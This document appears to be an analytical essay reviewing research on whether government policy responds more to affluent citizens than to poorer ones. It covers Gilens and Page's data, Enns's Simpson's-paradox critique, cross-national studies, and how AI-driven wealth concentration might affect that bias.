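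One of Bhatti and Erikson's two sources was the Annenberg election surveys of 2000 and 2004, with about 155,000 respondents. The weights from these surveys were 1.02 for low-income opinion, 2.06 for middle-income opinion and 3.72 for high-income opinion. Bartels found the same order, but these estimates were so uncertain that the difference between rich and poor was not statistically significant. The other source was exit polls from 2004, which covered an average of 1,350 voters per state. In the main analysis of these polls, low-income opinion had the largest weight, which Bhatti and Erikson themselves found implausible.

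Having more respondents did not help, because rich and poor people in the same state had similar ideologies. In the exit polls, the correlations between the three groups' average positions across states ranged from 0.75 to 0.90. If both rich and poor voters in Alabama are conservative, we can't tell from the state's senators' conservative voting records which group they are following. Bhatti and Erikson therefore say that their findings do not directly contradict Bartels. I would treat the Senate result as weak evidence that senators respond unequally to rich and poor people, and I would not treat the failure to reproduce it as evidence that they respond equally.

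General ideology may also be the wrong thing to measure. In Bartels's survey, the poor were slightly more likely than the rich to call themselves conservative, but that is weak evidence of whether they wanted a higher minimum wage. A later study of 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015, *The Party or the Purse?* (2019), found that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. Party mattered more than income when senators had to take sides, and Democrats voted as the poor wanted more often than Republicans did.

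### Whether the affluent stand in for the very rich

None of these studies measured what billionaires want, and Gilens writes that his book "is not about plutocrats". In 2010, a household at the 90th percentile earned about $135,000. Enns gives the example of a family with two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, and doubts that such people dominate American politics.

In a 2017 book that Enns quotes, Gilens and Page themselves suspect that much of the influence they detected belongs to the "truly wealthy", who can give thousands or millions of dollars to candidates and political committees. On this account, the preferences of the affluent predict policy because they resemble those of much richer people.

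The direct evidence for that resemblance is thin. Gilens and Page cite a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, in which the views of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10% and at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. But the top 2% in the survey were 76 people with family incomes of at least $350,000, and few of them can have been in the top 0.1% by wealth.

Gilens and Page argue that using the affluent as a stand-in for the very rich makes their estimate of elite influence too low, because an imperfect measure usually weakens an association. This is reasonable if the very rich want the same things as the affluent, only more strongly, but less convincing on issues where their interests conflict, such as taxes on very high incomes. Gilens found that more than 65% of the affluent favoured raising these taxes, as did more than 75% of the poor and the middle class.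 Yet the average income tax rate on the top 1% fell under President Reagan, rose under President Clinton, and was only slightly higher in 2002 than in 1981. The very rich may have blocked larger increases, or the general difficulty of changing federal policy may have been enough to prevent them.

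## Whether the data can show whose preferences count

Critics of Gilens and Page have mostly accepted their list of 1,779 policies and their record of what the government did about each. They dispute whether anyone can use that record to separate the influence of affluent people from the influence of everyone else, when the two groups usually want the same things. In these data, support at the 90th income percentile has a correlation of 0.94 with support at the 50th percentile and 0.84 with support at the 10th.

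### Counting wins when majorities disagree

One way round the problem is to count who won when the two groups clearly disagreed. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) compared what a majority of the middle class and a majority of the affluent wanted on each policy. The two majorities agreed on 1,594 policies, or 89.6%. (The 0.94 correlation means that the policies most popular with one group are usually the most popular with the other. It doesn't measure how often the groups agree, though the podcast Strength In Numbers describes it as agreement "about 94 percent of the time".) On the remaining 185 policies, the affluent got what they wanted 98 times, or 53%, and the middle class 87 times, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

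This result is less even than it sounds, because stopping a proposal counts as a win and most proposals fail whoever supports them. The middle class had the easier task, since it opposed change in 107 of the 185 disagreements. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted these proposals at random, at the actual rate of 32%, the middle class would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened.

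Adoption rates allow a fairer comparison. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the affluent majority favoured, and 26% of those that only the middle-class majority favoured. Branham and colleagues report that this difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), though a standard two-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.09.

Their counts for all three income groups show a larger difference between the poor and the affluent.

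| Majorities in favour | Policies | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 23.8% |
| Poor only | 70 | 18.6% |
| Middle class only | 24 | 37.5% |
| Affluent only | 91 | 38.5% |
| Poor and middle class | 54 | 20.4% |
| Poor and affluent | 16 | 31.2% |
| Middle class and affluent | 97 | 34.0% |
| All three | 881 | 40.0% |

The rows add up to 188 policies that the affluent favoured and the poor opposed, and the government adopted 36% of them. It adopted only 19% of the 124 policies that the poor favoured and the affluent opposed. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although some of the survey questions overlap, so the cases are not fully independent. When the affluent opposed a policy, the government was no more likely to adopt it if the poor and the middle class both supported it than if no group did.

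The affluent sometimes pushed policy to the left. Branham and colleagues could classify 166 of the 185 disagreements between the affluent and the middle class as liberal, conservative or neither. Over middle-class opposition, the affluent got 15 conservative changes and 8 liberal ones, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486. They also blocked 20 liberal changes and 11 conservative ones. Branham and colleagues conclude that policy ended up only slightly to the right of where the middle class would have put it, though they concede that small differences can accumulate over the years. Their tally also gives every policy the same weight, so a large tax cut counts the same as a minor foreign policy decision.

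### When both groups rank policies alike

The middle class may be well represented by coincidence even on policies where its level of support differs from that of the affluent. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) gives a hypothetical case in which 72% of middle-income people want more school funding and 52% want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60% and 40% of the affluent. The preference gap is 12 points on both policies, yet both groups put school funding first. A government that has limited money and time and starts with the most popular proposals would begin with school funding whichever group it listened to.

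Support for a policy among the middle class is usually close to support among the affluent. The two differed by more than 10 points on only 18% of policies, and even on those the correlation between their levels of support was 0.68. Enns then estimated what would have happened if the government had ignored the affluent and responded to the middle class as strongly as Gilens had found it responded to the affluent (a slope of 0.47). By this estimate, a policy with 60% support among the affluent and 45% among the middle class has a 34% chance of adoption if the government follows the affluent, and 28% if it follows the middle class.

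For about two-thirds of the policies with large gaps, the new estimate fell within the margin of error of the old one, partly because the margins were wide. But the same exercise gave a different result for strong Democrats and strong Republicans, whose support differed by more than 10 points on 72% of the policies for which Enns had data. In that comparison, 76% of the new estimates fell outside the margin of error. Policy seems to have depended far more on which party's supporters the government followed than on whether it followed the 50th or the 90th income percentile.

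Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that he had always distinguished influence from congruence. He and Page had described ordinary citizens who get their way as "coincident beneficiaries". Gilens also doubted that coincidence was frequent enough to keep the middle class satisfied, and pointed out that the affluent were twice as likely to get the changes they strongly favoured. Enns answered that this comparison used only about 5% of the policies. If the middle class had done as well as the affluent on those, about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different, or 1.1% of the total.

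Twenty outcomes in 24 years is a small number, but those outcomes may matter a great deal. Gilens's examples included raising the minimum wage, which affects the pay of millions of people. The number could also grow if the middle class and the affluent disagreed more often.

### Estimating both groups' influence together

Gilens and Page's main model includes all 1,779 policies and estimates the influence of the middle class and the affluent at the same time. A high correlation between the two groups' preferences makes the estimates less precise, which the margins of error account for, but it doesn't by itself bias them.

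An earlier simulation, which Enns cites, suggested that the method is prone to badly underestimating middle-class influence. In about a fifth of the simulated datasets, the method's estimate was near zero, even though the true effect was more than half as large as that of the affluent. Gilens objected that the simulation had discarded about 95% of the datasets it generated. It kept those in which each group's separate association with policy resembled the real one, and in these, middle-class opinion tended by chance to have a weak association with policy. When Gilens kept every dataset, fewer than 1% produced near-zero estimates. His rerun also replaced yes-or-no outcomes with a continuous measure, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, but his objection to discarding those datasets is sound.

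Errors in measuring opinion are a more serious problem. Without a correction for them, the model gives a coefficient of −0.93 for the middle class and 1.66 for the affluent. Taken literally, the negative coefficient would mean that middle-class support makes the government less likely to adopt a policy. Gilens and Page call these results implausible and attribute them to errors that the income groups share. For example, if a question's wording nudges everyone towards "yes", measured support rises in every group although nobody's opinion has changed.

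To estimate this shared error, Gilens found 161 sets of similar questions that pollsters had asked in the same year. Answers from two income groups moved together more closely when both groups answered the same version of a question than when they answered different versions. Gilens treated all of this difference as shared error and concluded that it made up 17% of the covariance between middle-class and affluent support.

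Enns argues that the true figure must be lower, because answers to two versions of a question also differ for other reasons. Two surveys interview different random samples, and opinions can change within a year. People may also have good reasons to answer the two versions differently. In one pair, one question asked about making privacy violations a crime and the other asked about penalties that "could put companies out of business". Support for the harsher version was 13 to 16 points lower in every income group, presumably because people thought it went too far.

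The estimates change drastically with the correction.

| Correction for measurement error | Middle class | Affluent | Interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error only (Gilens and Page) | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Random error only | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 | 0.45 |

Correcting for random error alone reverses the original finding: only the middle class appears to have influence. This version is no more trustworthy than the original, because random and shared error are different problems and it corrects only one. Correcting for both seems the most reasonable choice, but it gives absurd numbers. Enns also reran Gilens's three-group model with 3,744 combinations of smaller amounts of shared error. More than half produced either a clear positive effect for the poor or the middle class, or a clear negative effect of the kind Gilens considers implausible. The estimate for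 interest groups barely changes, because their positions are nearly unrelated to public opinion.

### How keeping only the disagreements can mislead

Gilens's other approach was to analyze only policies on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Many later researchers copied this approach, but Enns argued in 2026 that it can make a government appear to respond to only one group when it responds equally to both.

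The cause is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within each of two sets of data disappears or reverses in the combined data. The following small example adapts one that a reader posted below *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, a discussion between Enns and the statistician Andrew Gelman on Gelman's blog.

Suppose a government's chance of adopting a proposal equals the average of poor and rich people's support for it, plus 10 percentage points if the rich support it more than the poor do, or minus 10 points if they support it less.

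| Proposal | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Average | Adjustment | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | none | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% | +10 | 60% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | −10 | 40% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% | none | 80% |

Both groups' support has the same weight in this formula. If poor people's support for B rises from 30% to 40%, the chance of adoption rises from 60% to 65%. If rich people's support rises from 70% to 80% instead, the chance also rises to 65%. The true slope for each group is therefore 0.5, as long as the change doesn't affect which group is keener.

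A researcher who doesn't know the formula has to infer it from the outcomes. If the researcher uses all four proposals and looks at one group at a time, the slope is 0.54 for the poor and 0.85 for the rich. The estimate for the rich is too high, but both groups clearly appear to matter. Now suppose the researcher keeps only B and C, the proposals on which the groups disagree. As poor people's support rises from 30% to 70%, the chance of adoption falls from 60% to 40%, a slope of −0.5. The slope for the rich is +0.5. The government seems to do the opposite of what the poor want, even though it gives their support the same weight as rich people's support.

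The example exaggerates the real pattern. Its adjustments put proposals that the rich like more 20 points ahead of equally popular ones that they like less, while the comparable difference between the affluent and the middle class is about 10 points. Among policies that majorities of both groups supported, Branham and colleagues found that the government adopted 44% of those more popular with the affluent and 35% of those more popular with the middle class. Among policies that both majorities opposed, it adopted 28% and 17%, respectively.

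Gilens's data have the same structure on a larger scale. The poor and the affluent differed by more than 10 points on 723 policies. The affluent liked some of these more, and the poor liked the rest more. Within each set, the government was more likely to adopt policies that had more support among the poor. But it adopted a larger share of the policies that the affluent liked more, and these tended to have less support among the poor because of how Gilens selected them. Combining the sets therefore flattens the slope for the poor and makes the slope for the affluent steeper.

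To check whether this could produce Gilens's results, Enns simulated 1,000 datasets with the same averages, ranges and correlations as the real ones. In the simulation, the poor and the affluent had equal influence (a true slope of 0.164 each), and policies that the affluent liked more had a higher baseline chance of adoption, as in the real data. Enns then kept only the policies with a preference gap, as Gilens had. The typical estimated slopes were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. Gilens's findings are therefore what one would expect if the two groups' support counted equally and the baseline chance of adoption differed.

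Enns re-estimated the slopes from the real data in two ways. The first method added a *group intercept*, a term that gives the policies the affluent liked more their own baseline chance of adoption. The second matched each of these policies with one that the affluent liked less but that had a similar level of support, and dropped the policies without a match.

| Method | Poor | Affluent, compared with the poor | Middle class | Affluent, compared with the middle class |
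|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilens's original | 0.02 | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| With group intercept | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| After matching | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

With the group intercept, the slopes for the poor and the affluent are almost equal. The slope of 0.33 for the poor is large enough to matter. Among policies that the affluent liked more, a rise in poor people's support from 30% to 70% goes with a rise in the chance of adoption from 38% to 51%. The middle-class estimates are less certain. The slope of 0.25 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Matching gives 0.66 but leaves only 166 policies.

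Other researchers had applied the gap method to men and women and got results that are hard to believe. One analysis found no responsiveness to women, and another found that women's support made a policy less likely to pass, although women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men. When Enns adds a group intercept, the slopes for women become clearly positive, at 0.52 and 0.38. The gap method also shows no statistically clear responsiveness to Democrats or independents over more than two decades, including years when Democrats controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. These cases suggest that the method tends to give the less favoured group a slope near zero whatever its real influence.

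### Equal influence or rule by one group

Enns shows that it would also be wrong to conclude from the corrected slopes that the government responds to the poor and the affluent about equally. He simulated two more kinds of government, one that responded only to the affluent and one that responded only to the poor, and analysed them with the same corrections.

| Simulated government | Poor, with group intercept | Affluent, with group intercept | Poor, after matching | Affluent, after matching |
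|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds equally to both | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Responds only to the affluent | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Responds only to the poor | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The three governments are almost impossible to tell apart. The real estimates with the group intercept, 0.33 and 0.31, would fit any of them. Each regression includes only one group's support, and the correlation between the groups' support is 0.60 even among policies with a preference gap. Policies with more support among the affluent usually have more support among the poor too, so a group that the government ignores completely still appears to influence it.

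Gilens's data therefore can neither support nor refute the claim that the government ignores the poor and the middle class. Some accounts of the paper miss that the data can't refute it. Strength In Numbers, for example, says the paradox had "obscured an underlying relationship of responsiveness to the poor", which assumes that the relationship exists. Enns himself thinks nobody can tell from these data whether it does.

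### Whether a higher baseline is an advantage

In Enns's regression for the affluent, a policy that half of them supported had about a 38% chance of adoption if they supported it more than the poor did, and about 24% if they supported it less. This difference in the group intercept needs an explanation. Gelman thought the result sounded close to what people had already understood from Gilens, and asked whether the political conclusion had changed much. He read "politicians listen to rich people, not you" as a claim that had always been relative, and said nobody took it to mean that other voters had no influence at all.

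Enns disagrees on both points. He thinks many people did take the claim literally, and that the claim discourages them from taking part in politics. He also doubts that the higher baseline benefits the affluent. In 1986, only 17% of the affluent supported cutting Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, by $700 million, but even fewer of the poor did (6%). The cut was therefore in the set with the higher chance of adoption, even though the great majority of affluent people didn't want it. Conversely, 81% of the affluent supported government help for students who could not afford college, but this policy was in the set with the lower chance because 94% of the poor supported it.

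These examples show that the higher baseline doesn't always help the affluent, but it may still help them on balance. The cases that matter most here are those where the two groups want opposite outcomes. In Branham and colleagues' counts, 36% of the changes that the affluent majority wanted and the poor majority opposed passed, against 19% of those that the poor majority wanted and the affluent majority opposed. That is an advantage for the affluent in the ordinary sense of the word, whether or not they caused it.

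Among policies with equal support from the affluent, those the poor liked less were more likely to be adopted, and the cause is still uncertain. If the government simply followed the affluent, the poor's opinion would make no difference to a policy's chances. It's hard to believe that politicians hold poor people's approval against a policy. Enns also finds it implausible that they track the difference between the two groups' opinions, since they rarely have such detailed polls and would have little reason to use them that way. Errors in measuring affluent opinion could contribute. Another explanation, which Enns takes from the political scientist Robert Erikson, is that the proposals poorer people prefer face more obstacles. Business lobbies, the very rich or politicians may oppose them.

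Whether the groups have equal influence depends on which explanation is right, as the four proposals show. Suppose politicians apply the 10-point adjustment according to which group is keener. If rich people's support for proposal C rises from 30% to 80%, its chance of adoption rises by 45 points, because the adjustment changes from −10 to +10. If poor people's support for proposal B rises from 30% to 80%, its chance rises by only 5 points, because the adjustment changes from +10 to −10. The rich then have far more influence, although the formula gives both groups' support the same weight. But if the adjustment comes from lobbyists who favour B and oppose C whatever the public thinks, each of these rises in support adds 25 points to the proposal's chance. The two groups then have equal influence, and the lobbyists also have some.

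If Erikson's explanation is right, Gilens is wrong about who has influence but right that policy leans towards the better-off. The affluent would also matter less to the argument about AI wealth. Enns suggests that billionaires or the largest companies may get their way at the expense of at least the bottom 90% of the population, which would be a more extreme inequality than Gilens described. Gilens's data can't confirm this because they don't cover billionaires.

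### The public as a whole and business groups

Since the income groups are so hard to separate, Enns combined them and compared the general public with organised interests. These are much easier to separate, because the correlation between public opinion and the positions of business groups is only −0.07. The coefficient was 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, so each coefficient covers the measure's full range. Going from the least popular policy to the most popular multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22, and going from the strongest business opposition to the strongest support multiplies them by about 11.

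The difference between the public and business groups is not statistically significant. When Enns allowed for random measurement error, the public's coefficient was almost twice that of business groups (2.73 against 1.41).

This is good evidence that popular policies are more likely to pass even when business groups' positions are the same, but it is weak evidence about how influence is distributed within the public. Support among the general public correlates at 0.95 with support among the affluent, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still appear to respond to the public as a whole. The result also doesn't cover obscure matters that pollsters rarely ask about, where business groups may have most of their success.

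Better evidence would have to come from situations where the groups' preferences aren't correlated, or where researchers can vary who makes a request. Enns recommends field experiments, surveys of specific groups, and studies that link donations to what legislators do. Some researchers have used real votes instead of polls. Enns describes a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington that compared California legislators' positions on 77 issues with how residents of the state's poorest and richest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. It did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented. Votes on actual proposals measure preferences more reliably than estimates from survey income brackets, but a match between legislators' positions and poor neighbourhoods' votes doesn't show that those residents influenced the legislators.

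## Whether the gap grows with inequality

If concentrated wealth increases policy's bias towards the rich, that bias should be stronger in more unequal countries and should grow when a country becomes more unequal. A bias that was about the same everywhere would still be unfair, but it would give little reason to expect AI wealth to make it worse. Researchers have mostly tested this using income rather than wealth, because opinion surveys rarely record what people own.

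### Thirty European countries

*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) is the broadest comparison. It covers about 3,000 policy proposals from surveys of about two million people in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017. Research assistants checked whether each proposed change had happened within five years.

Persson and Sundell measured congruence by the share of a group that agreed with the outcome. If 60% of poor people favour a tax cut, they score 60 when the government makes the cut and 40 when it doesn't.

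| Income group | Average support for a proposal | Average congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | 51.3% | 53.7% |
| Middle 60% | 49.8% | 55.1% |
| Top 20% | 48.0% | 57.1% |

The gap between rich and poor is only 3.4 percentage points, but it is consistent. It lies between 2 and 5 points in most of the countries, and the rich had higher congruence than the poor on 64% of the proposals.

Some of the gap may come from governments leaving things as they are, rather than from whom they listen to. Poor people supported change slightly more often than rich people did, so they lose out when nothing changes. If governments had adopted a random 30% of the proposals, the rich would still have come out 1.3 points ahead. The ranking also depends on the measure. When Persson and Sundell counted how often policy matched what a majority of each group wanted, the middle class did best, at 51%, followed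 by the rich at 48% and the poor at 40%.

They then tested whether the gap between rich and poor was related to income inequality, voter turnout, union membership or rules requiring campaigns to disclose their donors. None of the four had a statistically significant relationship with the gap.

This is a weak test of whether the gap grows with inequality. If the Gini coefficient is measured from 0 to 1, as the size of the estimate suggests, a rise of 0.10 is associated with a gap 0.6 points narrower, with a margin of error from 3.5 points narrower to 2.2 points wider. The data are therefore compatible with a rise of that size eliminating the gap or widening it by almost two-thirds.

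The margin is wide partly because the model gives each country and each year its own baseline. The country baselines remove lasting differences between equal and unequal countries, leaving only changes within each country, which tend to be small. The year baselines remove any rise in inequality that all of Europe shared. These precautions are sensible, since Denmark differs from Portugal in many ways besides inequality, but they leave little variation for estimating the relationship. The country averages don't suggest a strong relationship either. Denmark has much more equal incomes than Portugal, yet in both countries congruence was about 58% for the poor and just over 60% for the rich.

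Income inequality is also a poor measure of concentrated wealth. If a company founder's shares double in value, the founder becomes far more powerful, but the Gini coefficient for household income may not change until the founder sells some of them. The measure of campaign rules covers only disclosure, so the result doesn't show whether spending limits or public funding would help.

### Why the United States doesn't stand out

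If inequality widens the gap in political influence, the gap should be unusually large in the United States, because it has more unequal incomes, weaker unions and more private money in its campaigns than other rich democracies. Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, looked for this pattern in 1,163 estimates of responsiveness from 25 studies. In about two-thirds of the comparisons between rich and poor, policy or legislators' votes responded more to the rich, and in 12% they responded more to the poor. The most common result, in 32% of comparisons, was that policy moved with the opinions of the rich and against those of the poor.

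That extreme result depends heavily on the statistical model. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate that it appears 59% of the time when researchers put several income groups into one model, but only 8% when each group has its own. Rich and poor people usually want similar things, so governments would be unlikely to follow one group and defy the other so often. But modeling each group separately can make an ignored group look influential.

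The gap between rich and poor was smaller in the United States than elsewhere. The extreme result appeared in about three in ten American comparisons and seven in ten from other countries. In comparisons of the rich and the middle class, there was hardly any difference. The evidence from outside the United States is thin, with only eight studies and 48 usable comparisons between rich and poor. Elkjær and Klitgaard suspect that the choice of statistical model also contributed to the result, because studies of other countries more often put several groups into one model. They doubt that this explains why poor Europeans don't clearly have more political influence than poor Americans.

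They suggest the cause may be something all these countries share, such as differences in political knowledge. Richer people tend to follow politics more closely, so their answers to pollsters may be less random and closer to what a government could realistically do. Policy would then match their answers better in every country, even if richer people had no extra influence.

Comparing US states avoids some of the problems of comparing countries, since the states share a constitution and the same two main parties. Elkjær and Klitgaard describe one such study, by Rigby and Wright, that does link inequality to the bias. The platforms of Democratic state parties responded most strongly to people with high incomes, especially in states with high inequality, while Republican platforms responded about equally to middle and high incomes. The Democratic result is consistent with inequality making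 the bias worse, but platforms are promises rather than policies, and a very unequal state such as New York differs from a more equal one such as Utah in many other ways.

### Governing parties in four European countries

Researchers in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden have built data sets like the one Gilens built for the United States. A study that pooled them covers nearly 2,000 proposals from 1960 to 2016 and whether the government acted on each within two years. On average across the four countries, the slope relating support to adoption was about half as steep for the middle class as for the affluent, and about a quarter as steep for the poor as for the affluent.

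When the study kept only proposals on which preferences differed by at least 10 points, the slopes for the poor and the middle class fell to about zero. Gilens got the same result for the United States, but Enns showed with the American data that Simpson's paradox can produce it whichever group a government follows. So Sweden and the United States may look alike because researchers used the same method in both.

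The study's main model uses all the proposals and relates each one's chance of adoption to the gap between affluent and middle-class support, holding middle-class support constant. Proposals that the affluent supported 10 points more than the middle class did were about 9 points more likely to pass than proposals that both groups supported equally. The next table shows how this advantage varied with the parties in government.

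| Country | Advantage with no left-wing parties in government | Advantage with only left-wing parties in government |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 21 points | 11 points |
| Netherlands | 15 points | 2 points |
| Sweden | 9 points | 1 point |
| Norway | −2 points | 14 points |

In Sweden, the bias towards the affluent almost disappeared when the left governed alone. The German and Dutch differences are in the same direction but could be due to chance. The second Dutch figure is also an extrapolation, since left-wing parties held only about a quarter of Dutch cabinet posts on average. Norway's reversal disappears when the analysis covers only economic and welfare policy, possibly because left-wing parties there sided with well-off city voters on other issues.

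The sizes of these advantages are doubtful. The model implies that when no left-wing parties are in government, a 10-point rise in middle-class support lowers the chance of adoption by about 9 points if affluent support stays the same, which is implausible. Gilens's data gave a similar result, which he attributed to errors in measuring opinion. The same errors probably inflate the affluent's advantage here. The comparison between left-wing and right-wing governments is more reliable, as long as the errors are about equally large under both.

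The study also found that before 1998, right-leaning governments favoured the affluent on economic and welfare policy, while left-leaning ones seem to have responded more to poor and middle-income people than to the affluent. Since 1998, both have favoured the affluent, and the bias of right-leaning governments seems to have grown.

The growing bias is consistent with rising inequality giving the affluent more influence, but there are other possible explanations. Social democratic parties moved towards the political centre in the 1990s, which could by itself explain the change on the left. Germany enters the data only in 1998 and had the largest bias towards the affluent of the four countries, so its addition may account for some of the apparent growth. The increase is also small enough to be due to chance.

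### Yearly changes and long-run levels

All these studies measure whether governments make the changes people want. A government could follow the rich on each year's changes and still end up with the welfare state that the middle class prefers. Elkjær and Iversen (2020), in *The Political Representation of Economic Interests*, argue that this has happened. Using data from 21 democracies, they found that short-term changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich, while its long-run level followed those of the middle class.

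Their explanation again relies on political knowledge. For example, when a recession is about to push up spending on unemployment benefits, well-informed people, who tend to be better off, may see that spending needs to rise and tell pollsters they favour an increase, while others give their usual answer. The change in spending will then match what better-off people said, even if the middle class decides how generous benefits are over the long run. Elkjær and Iversen used simulations to show that this could make the rich look dominant in a country where the middle class was in charge.

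Bartels disputes Elkjær and Iversen's evidence on long-run levels. When he added a measure of which parties had governed each country, the model fitted the data much better and the apparent influence of the middle class disappeared. The middle class could still have had influence by choosing the governing party, but Bartels found that its opinions explained little about which parties governed. Elkjær and Iversen reply that the middle class remains pivotal in the kind of model Bartels prefers. The data cover only 21 countries, so small changes to the model can easily reverse the result.

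Elkjær and Iversen (2022) also question whether opinion polls are the right evidence, since people who know little about policy may still vote for a party that serves their class. They instead examined who gains and loses from taxes, benefits and public services in 18 rich democracies between 1974 and 2016. Households near the middle of the income distribution received more than they paid, by an average of 5% of the net income of the richest tenth. This percentage stayed steady or rose slightly while incomes at the top pulled away from the rest, so the amount the middle class received grew relative to its own income.

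This is the strongest evidence against the premise that greater inequality makes policy favour the rich more. It covers four decades of rising inequality and measures what people received instead of what they told pollsters. If the richest tenth had used their growing incomes to gain power over taxes and spending, the percentage should have fallen.

The evidence has two important limits. If income at the 90th percentile rises from twice the median to two and a half times it, the estimated effect on the middle class's 5% is close to zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of almost 4. Elkjær and Iversen's data also cap household income at ten times the median, so a billionaire looks no richer than a successful surgeon, and a tax advantage that helped only billionaires would hardly show up.

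The United States, which had the most unequal incomes, also shared its growth less evenly than the other countries. Average American incomes after taxes, benefits and public services grew by 77% between 1980 and 2016, but those of the middle fifth grew by 56% and those of the poorest fifth by 33%. In Europe, average incomes grew by 59%, and growth for both groups was within five percentage points of that. But the United States is only one country, and Elkjær and Iversen attribute part of the difference to racism, which weakens support for helping the poor, and to the growing number of single-adult households.

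### Party control in the United States

Which party governs also makes a large difference in the United States. *Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in U.S. Lawmaking* (Markarian, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) compared the opinions of 520,000 Americans on 134 policy items with what happened to each item between 2006 and 2022. It counts a person as winning when a policy they support becomes law or one they oppose fails. Black Americans won about 55% of the time under Democratic presidents and 38% under Republican ones. For white Americans, the figures were 51% and 48%.

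Over the whole period, these differences largely cancelled out, partly because Democrats held the presidency for about three-fifths of it. The racial gaps under each party barely changed when Markarian and colleagues controlled for income, education, age and gender, so they do not simply reflect differences between rich and poor.

In *Which groups win policy under each party?* (2026), an episode of a political science podcast, Markarian told Grossmann about a follow-up study of income. Overall, people earning over $150,000 a year did not get the policies they wanted much more often than people with lower incomes, but they had an advantage under Republican governments. Lower-income Americans were more likely to get what they wanted from the House of Representatives than from the Senate, where the filibuster (a rule that lets a minority block most bills) kept many policies they favoured from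 reaching a vote.

Gilens found a strong bias towards the affluent in data that ended shortly before Markarian's began. If greater inequality always meant a larger bias, the more recent data should show a larger one. Markarian thinks the Democratic Party has become better at representing workers since the 1990s, but adds that the two projects also used different questions and methods.

The new data could not have shown a large income gap in win rates. On the average policy item, support differed by only 4.9 points between people earning over $150,000 and people earning under $30,000. Even if the government had always chosen the outcome that the higher earners liked more, their win rate would have been only 4.9 points higher, so a small gap is compatible with complete control by the rich. Black and white Americans differed by 15.4 points on average, so the gap in their win rates could have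 been much larger.

The evidence on party control is also limited, despite the 520,000 respondents. It rests on 134 policy items and a handful of governments, and the same party usually held both the presidency and the Senate, so their effects are hard to separate.

If the bias depends on who governs, wealth could increase it by changing who wins elections. Suppose that the affluent get the policies they want 2 percentage points more often than everyone else under one party and 6 points more often under the other. If the parties govern for equal periods, the affluent have an average advantage of 4 points. If donations help the second party govern three-quarters of the time, the average rises to 5 points, even though neither party treats anyone differently. Comparing the parties' responsiveness would not reveal this increase. Voters could reverse it, however, by electing the first party more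 often.

### Inequality outside the observed range

In Trammell and Patel's scenario for full automation, the US income Gini rises from 0.42 to about 0.95, far beyond anything on record. If Persson and Sundell's estimate is extended in a straight line over that rise, the congruence gap could end up anywhere from about 15 points in favour of the poor to about 15 points in favour of the rich. That range is too wide for the estimate to be useful as a forecast, even if a straight line is realistic.

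The gap in political influence probably doesn't grow steadily with inequality. It could level off, because the very rich may already have as much access to politicians as they can use. It could also grow suddenly. Unions, parties and newspapers that rely on small payments from many people might survive a moderate fall in those people's share of income, then collapse when too few can afford to pay.

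Much of the growth in inequality could also occur within what these studies treat as a single group. If income moves from doctors and engineers to the founders of AI companies, the top fifth may still receive the same share of national income and give pollsters much the same answers. The founders would have far more money to spend on politics, but none of the measures of responsiveness or congruence would reflect the change.

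The studies also all cover democracies where firms and governments still depended on most people's work. Europe's welfare states developed in countries with strong unions and left-wing parties, whose power came partly from workers' ability to strike. If dependence on workers has kept the gap to a few percentage points, the gap's past stability is weak evidence that it would stay small once AI could do most of the work.

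## What the very rich want and the power that comes with ownership

An owner's political power changes policy only if the owner wants something that other people don't. We can learn little from studies of the affluent about what the very rich want, because the very rich are much richer. Enns points out that some political networks of very rich donors expect members to give more each year than an affluent household earns, which was just over $155,000 in 2022.

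### Where the wealthy and the public disagree

In 2011, the political scientists Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 people from a random sample of wealthy households in the Chicago area. Their average wealth was $14 million, and the median was $7.5 million. They differed most from the public on social spending. Only 35% agreed that the federal government should spend whatever is necessary to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87% of the public. Forty percent of the wealthy supported a minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78% of the public, and 17% supported heavy taxes on the rich to redistribute wealth, compared with 52% of the public. The wealthy were also less supportive of regulating business than the public was.

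Across the survey's 66 policy questions, Enns calculates a correlation of 0.67 between the views of the wealthy and those of the general public. Together with the 0.94 correlation between the affluent and the middle class in Gilens's data, this limits how closely the affluent can resemble the wealthy:

highest possible correlation = 0.94 × 0.67 + √[(1 − 0.94²) × (1 − 0.67²)] ≈ 0.88

These figures imply that the affluent are closer to the middle class than to the wealthy. Enns therefore rejects using the preferences of the affluent as a proxy for those of the very rich.

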